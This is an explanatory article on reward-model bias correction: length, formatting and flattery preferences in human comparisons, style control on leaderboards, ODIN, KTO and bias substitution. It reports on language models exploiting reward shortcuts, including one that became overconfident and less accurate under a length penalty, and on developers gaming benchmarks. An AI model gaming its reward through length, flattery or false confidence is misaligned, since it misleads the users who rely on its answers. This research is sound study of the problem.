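This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the judge adds an assumption about what counts as a mistake. For some biases, that assumption was backwards. Horter and colleagues used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find these cases and reversed the judge's scores, which is the choice between $R$ and $-R$ that behaviour alone couldn't settle. The method also depends heavily on how well the judge detects each bias. Compared with a fixed sensitivity, the share of correct answers rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judge detected more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four that it detected less than 55% of the time.

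Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism when a language model overrules what people say they prefer. The risk is smaller for questions with a correct answer, such as the Linda problem. But there is no agreed answer to whether someone should take 3,000 for sure or an 80% chance of 4,000. Marking the sure 3,000 as a mistake would mean taking a side in the dispute that Slovic and Tversky's participants couldn't settle.

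## Correction terms in reward models trained on human comparisons

Companies that build chatbots have to decide which human choices to treat as mistakes. They train their models partly on people's judgements of which of two answers is better, and those judgements often favour answers that are long, neatly formatted, flattering or confident. Many builders regard some of these preferences as bias. A common correction is to add a term to the reward model to capture the bias, then discard that term and keep the rest of the reward.

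### Fitting a reward to pairwise judgements

A rater reads a question and two answers, A and B, and picks one. The reward model is a neural network that gives each answer a score $r$. The Bradley–Terry model of 1952 applies the logit choice rule to these scores with the sensitivity fixed at 1, so the log-odds of preferring A are $r(A) - r(B)$. Builders fit the network by maximum likelihood, adjusting its weights to minimise the sum of $-\ln P(\text{chosen over rejected})$ over all the comparisons. Adding the same number to the score of every answer to a question leaves these probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between those scores matter. Builders then train a language model to write answers that score highly.

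Training a language model on a reward model's scores can greatly amplify a mild preference among raters. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from Skywork, a dataset used to train many open reward models. When only one of the two answers used a list, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. If lists earn even slightly more reward, training can push the language model to use them everywhere.

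*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that builders "must explicitly decorrelate" reward from length. But it attributes length bias to longer answers being more likely to contain what the rater wanted, which sounds like a good reason to prefer them.

### A length term that comparisons can't pin down

Suppose the builder adds a term for length, with $\ell$ measured in hundreds of words:

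$$\ln\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = r(A) - r(B) + b\,[\ell(A) - \ell(B)].$$

The plan is to fit both parts, drop $b$ and train the language model on $r$. But $r$ can be any function of the answer, and a network that reads an answer can easily register how long it is. For any number $c$, we can therefore replace $r$ with $r + c\,\ell$ and $b$ with $b - c$. The right-hand side becomes

$$r(A) - r(B) + c\,[\ell(A) - \ell(B)] + (b - c)\,[\ell(A) - \ell(B)],$$

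and the two terms in $c$ cancel. No predicted choice changes.

For example, suppose raters prefer a 300-word answer to a 100-word answer 73% of the time, so the log-odds are about 1. All of these models fit:

| Length term $b$ | $r$(long) − $r$(short) | Predicted choice of the long answer | Answer with the higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 73% | Long |
| 0.5 | 0 | 73% | Neither |
| 1 | −1 | 73% | Short |

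This is a small case of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of splitting behaviour into a reward and a planner.

In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) checked whether more data would help. Their judges were language models, but the algebra is the same for human judges. They collected 48 sets of comparisons, moved the length coefficient by up to 1 in either direction and refitted the quality scores each time. The log-likelihood stayed the same to four decimal places, even for the largest sets, which had 6,320 comparisons each, 26 times as many as the smallest.

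Any single estimate of $b$ therefore comes from the researcher's prior. With the usual mild priors on quality and bias, Xu and colleagues show that it is approximately

$$\hat b \approx \frac{\text{Cov}(\text{apparent quality},\ \text{length})}{\text{Var}(\text{length})},$$

where apparent quality is the sum of quality and bias. The method therefore treats everything that goes with length as bias. If an extra 100 words really improves an answer by 0.5 and raters overvalue it by 0.2, the estimated bias is 0.7, and the corrected reward gives no credit for the improvement.

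Some biases are easier to measure, such as a judge's preference for whichever answer comes first. Showing the same two answers in both orders changes their positions but not their quality, so the experimenter can identify the preference from the comparisons.

### Leaderboards and style control

A leaderboard ranks language models, so it needs only one strength score for each, which makes it possible to estimate $b$. Suppose two equally strong models meet many times, and each wins 60% of the contests in which its answer is longer. Their strength scores can't explain this pattern because they are the same in every contest, so the regression has to attribute it to length.

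*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach to repair an automatic benchmark. In AlpacaEval, a version of GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. The score was easy to manipulate, since the baseline model won 22.9% of comparisons against its own standard answers when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. Dubois and colleagues fitted a logistic regression with terms for the model, the difficulty of the instruction and the difference in length. They then set the length term to zero and recalculated the win rates, which narrowed the range to 41.9–51.6%.

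The corrected ranking also agreed better with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers from two anonymous models. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the difference wasn't quite significant ($p = 0.07$). Arena's scores had no length correction at the time, so the improvement suggests that length influenced GPT-4's judgments more than people's. It isn't evidence that length influenced people too much.

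Dubois and colleagues also had to stop developers from exploiting the correction. A developer could truncate the answers that a model was going to get wrong anyway. The regression would then attribute those losses to length, and the corrected score would discount the errors. A penalty on large length coefficients prevents this, but it relies on the assumption that the model's ability explains most of its losses. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one model's corrected score still ranged from 23 to 29% depending on the length it was told to aim for.

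LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes a similar correction that Chatbot Arena adopted for human votes, covering length and three kinds of formatting. With the correction, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th place and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Length had a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, so much of the apparent preference for lists was a preference for length.

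The length coefficient may reflect something other than a preference for length. A model may write more when it has more to say, and LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right. The regression can estimate how votes change with length within a model's answers, but not how much of that change is justified.

These corrections also assume that style and substance add on the log-odds scale, and that style has the same effect for every kind of question. Arena's results from 2025, when it added emojis and tone to its controls, count against this. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them. A single coefficient for a very negative tone would average over people who wanted it and people who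 didn't.

A correction fitted in one domain may not transfer to another. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena noticed in August 2025 that style affected votes differently when models answered with web searches. It made the ordinary Bradley–Terry ranking the default for search again while it studied the difference. Arena now publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control, so readers can at least see how much the rankings depend on the correction.

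### Separate heads and prospect-theory losses

The leaderboards' solution doesn't work for a reward model because the model scores individual answers. One alternative is to give the network two outputs, or heads. In ODIN, a 2024 method by Lichang Chen and colleagues, the two heads together predict the rater's choice. Training pushes one head to correlate with length and the other to be uncorrelated with it, and the builder then discards the first head.

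This produces a unique answer only because it requires zero correlation. That requirement assumes that good answers are, on average, not longer than bad ones, which is the same assumption Xu and colleagues found in the prior. If the better answers in the training data really are longer, the quality head has to leave out part of what makes them better. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, cite a 2025 finding by Bu and colleagues that techniques for separating length from quality often overcorrect and perform poorly afterwards.

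Prospect theory entered the field by another route. Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in *KTO* (2024), trains a language model on single answers that people have marked as good or bad. It has no separate reward model. The implied reward $r$ of an answer is the logarithm of how much more likely the model has become to write it since training began, and the method compares this with a reference point $z$, the average change across the model's answers. The value of an answer is

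$$v = \lambda_D\,\sigma(\beta\,(r - z)) \text{ if good}, \qquad v = \lambda_U\,\sigma(\beta\,(z - r)) \text{ if bad},$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and training maximises the average $v$. The curve flattens out in both directions, like Tversky and Kahneman's value function, and setting $\lambda_U$ above $\lambda_D$ makes bad answers count for more.

KTO builds a human bias, loss aversion, into its loss function, whereas a length term is meant to subtract a bias. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO did as well as or better than methods that use pairs, and suggested that such losses work partly because they reflect human biases in decision-making. But KTO's value curve flattens out, which also limits the influence of wrongly labelled answers and would help whether or not raters are loss averse. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024), which applied KTO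 to image generators, notes its resilience to noisy preference data. The weights on desirable and undesirable answers, $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$, can also make up for having many more labels of one kind than the other. Good results with $\lambda_U$ above $\lambda_D$ would therefore be weak evidence of loss aversion. A better test would measure raters' loss aversion separately and check whether KTO works best at that value.

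KTO is still in use. *MR-Align* (2025), for example, adapts it to make models more factual. The original KTO paper does not claim that KTO is the best loss in every setting. Nothing in the formula corrects for length or flattery, so if raters mark long answers as good, a model trained with KTO will learn to write long answers.

### Changing one feature at a time

Better comparisons can supply some of the missing information. Xu and colleagues had judges compare terse and elaborate versions of the same content. If the model must give both versions the same quality score, the quality terms cancel and the choice depends only on the bias. With 40 pieces of content, moving the length coefficient by up to 1 changed the log-likelihood by as much as 172.7, whereas previously the same change had no effect.

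The method still assumes that the elaboration is worthless. Xu and colleagues could be fairly sure it was, because they wrote it to add no facts. In ordinary answers, the longer version may be clearer, in which case the preference for it is reasonable and the experiment measured it accurately.

Bharadwaj and colleagues avoided part of this problem by comparing reward models with human judges. For each of five features (length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness), they took 100 questions and had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to each one to exaggerate the feature. GPT-4o then rewrote the result to remove the feature, so that both answers in a pair had any side effects of rewriting. Three people judged each pair. Four reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs on average, and on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness. Across all five features, the correlation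 between having more of a feature and being preferred was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the models.

"Bias" here means that a reward model's judgements differ from people's. Such a difference is easier to establish and correct than an error in people's own judgements. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained the models on extra comparisons in which a good answer beat a worse one that exaggerated the feature. Average disagreement fell to 32.5%, with the largest improvements for vagueness and jargon, while scores on a general benchmark hardly changed.

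However, disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The original models had favored lists about as much as people did, and flattery less, so the training corrected for a bias they didn't have. With 100 pairs per feature, changes of this size are uncertain, but overcorrection also appears in other builders' models.

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on school maths problems, where they could hold correctness fixed. Each model scored a wrong answer of about 184 words against a correct one that was either concise (171 words) or padded (477 words). An older model did better when the correct answer was padded. Several newer ones, whose builders had selected training data to remove the bias toward long answers, did worse, sometimes scoring the short wrong answer above the padded correct one. Accuracy also fell by an average of 22.6% when the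 correct answer began with an expression of doubt.

One correction removes a direction from the reward model's internal activations for every answer before scoring it. The direction is the average activation for verbose answers minus the average for concise ones. This reduced the biases for length, confidence and position without a significant loss of accuracy on a general benchmark. It didn't work well for biases toward flattery or particular models' writing styles, which suggests that the network doesn't store these as a single direction that can be removed without affecting anything else.

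An experiment in *JudgmentBench* (2026) shows how hard it can be to change only the length of an answer. In the original comparisons, the better answer was also the longer one 99.3% of the time, and human raters preferred it 66.9% of the time. The researchers then generated new versions with the lengths reversed and asked the same people to judge again. If quality contributes $Q$ and length contributes $L$, the first preference is $Q + L$ and the second is $Q - L$, so the two measurements can be solved for $Q$ and $L$. But the researchers warn that this doesn't separate length bias from quality, because longer answers may contain more useful analysis and rewriting to a word count may change other features of the answer.

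Other methods rewrite answers during training. *DynaCF* (2026) removes formatting, wordiness and tone from the preferred answer while trying to keep its content, then measures how much the reward model's preference changes. It treats high sensitivity to the rewrite as reliance on a shortcut. When no valid rewrite exists, it sets the sensitivity to zero, so an answer whose style can't be separated from its content gets the same sensitivity score as one where style made no difference.

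Balancing the length of the training answers isn't enough to remove such shortcuts. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) audited artificial comparisons in which a stronger model wrote the preferred answer and a weaker one wrote the rejected answer. With one pair of Qwen models, the preferred answer was longer 82% of the time. Answer pairs from another model family, Olmo 2, differed little in length but still trained models poorly. The audit found that a simple classifier could tell the preferred answers in these pairs from the rejected ones by using bold type, hash marks and similar features.

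### Where the pressure goes

Most of these tests use the reward model to score a fixed set of answers. Training then produces new answers, chosen because they score well, and the correction may behave differently on those. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with reinforcement learning, four times with no penalty and four times with a penalty subtracted from the reward for every 100 tokens (word fragments).

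| | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, but the model became more confident and less often right. Lamparth and colleagues call this bias substitution. Reward models score confident answers higher, and expressions of doubt add length, so a model penalized for length drops them. Some of the loss in accuracy may simply come from shorter answers leaving less room for reasoning. In that case, the penalty removed real quality as well as shifting the bias from length to confidence.

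They also retested a published method that fits a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracts it. Across all the answers to a standard set of instructions, the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But the choice is always between answers to the same instruction, and in those comparisons all four of the newer reward models now favoured shorter answers, three of them with a stronger bias than before. Some instructions need longer answers than others, so a correction can remove the overall correlation and still be wrong for each instruction.

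Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score based on a fixed set of answers can show whether a correction removed a bias or moved it elsewhere, even if the score includes the true quality of every answer. The same corrected reward can improve one language model and damage another, depending on what each tended to write beforehand. They reviewed 30 published works on correcting rewards and found none that reported enough to show that a bias had been removed rather than moved. Twelve reported better results after training or selection but didn't measure the other biases that might have grown.

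The proposed remedy is to train at least two different language models on the corrected reward, then measure the quality, length, confidence and flattery of their answers. This is sensible, but it requires a trusted measure of quality and a list of features that count as bias. The human comparisons can't supply either, and a bias that isn't on the list could still grow unnoticed.

### When a correction is worth making

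The best argument for correcting anyway is that developers will exploit whatever is left uncorrected. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of Llama 4 in Chatbot Arena. A statement from the site, quoted by Willison (2025), described it as "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena's controls for style and tone lowered its rank. Raters see answers of ordinary length, so a mild preference for longer answers within that range is weak evidence that they would want answers five times as long. An imperfect correction may do less harm than optimizing a model for that preference without limit.

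A correction can also bring a judge much closer to the truth when the bias is real. Xu and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini on LLMBar, a set of answer pairs, in some of which the worse answer looks more impressive. On one subset of such pairs, adjusting for length and format raised the model's agreement with the right answers from 58% to 86%. They had fitted the adjustment using some of the right answers, so it had information that ordinary comparisons lack.

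Without such labels, the correction can remove real quality. On news summaries where people scored longer summaries higher, the model with a length term found 43% of the best summaries, compared with 52% for the model without one. In simulations, the correction stopped helping once the correlation between length and quality reached between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the set-up.

Raters also differ. If half of them like long answers and the other half dislike them equally, the estimated length term is zero and doesn't correct for either group's taste. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof by Qin and colleagues that researchers can't identify the mix of rater types from pairwise choices and need rankings of at least three answers. A term fitted to one group of raters may therefore be wrong for another, even if the questions stay the same.

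Xu and colleagues propose checking the correction against a few trusted comparisons and applying it only if it agrees with them at least as well as the uncorrected model does. In 6,000 trials at each sample size of ten or more trusted comparisons, this rule never applied the correction when length reflected real quality. Because the trials reused 60 sets of answers, the true error rate could be as high as 6%. With 40 trusted comparisons, the rule applied the correction in only 59% of the cases where length was irrelevant to quality.
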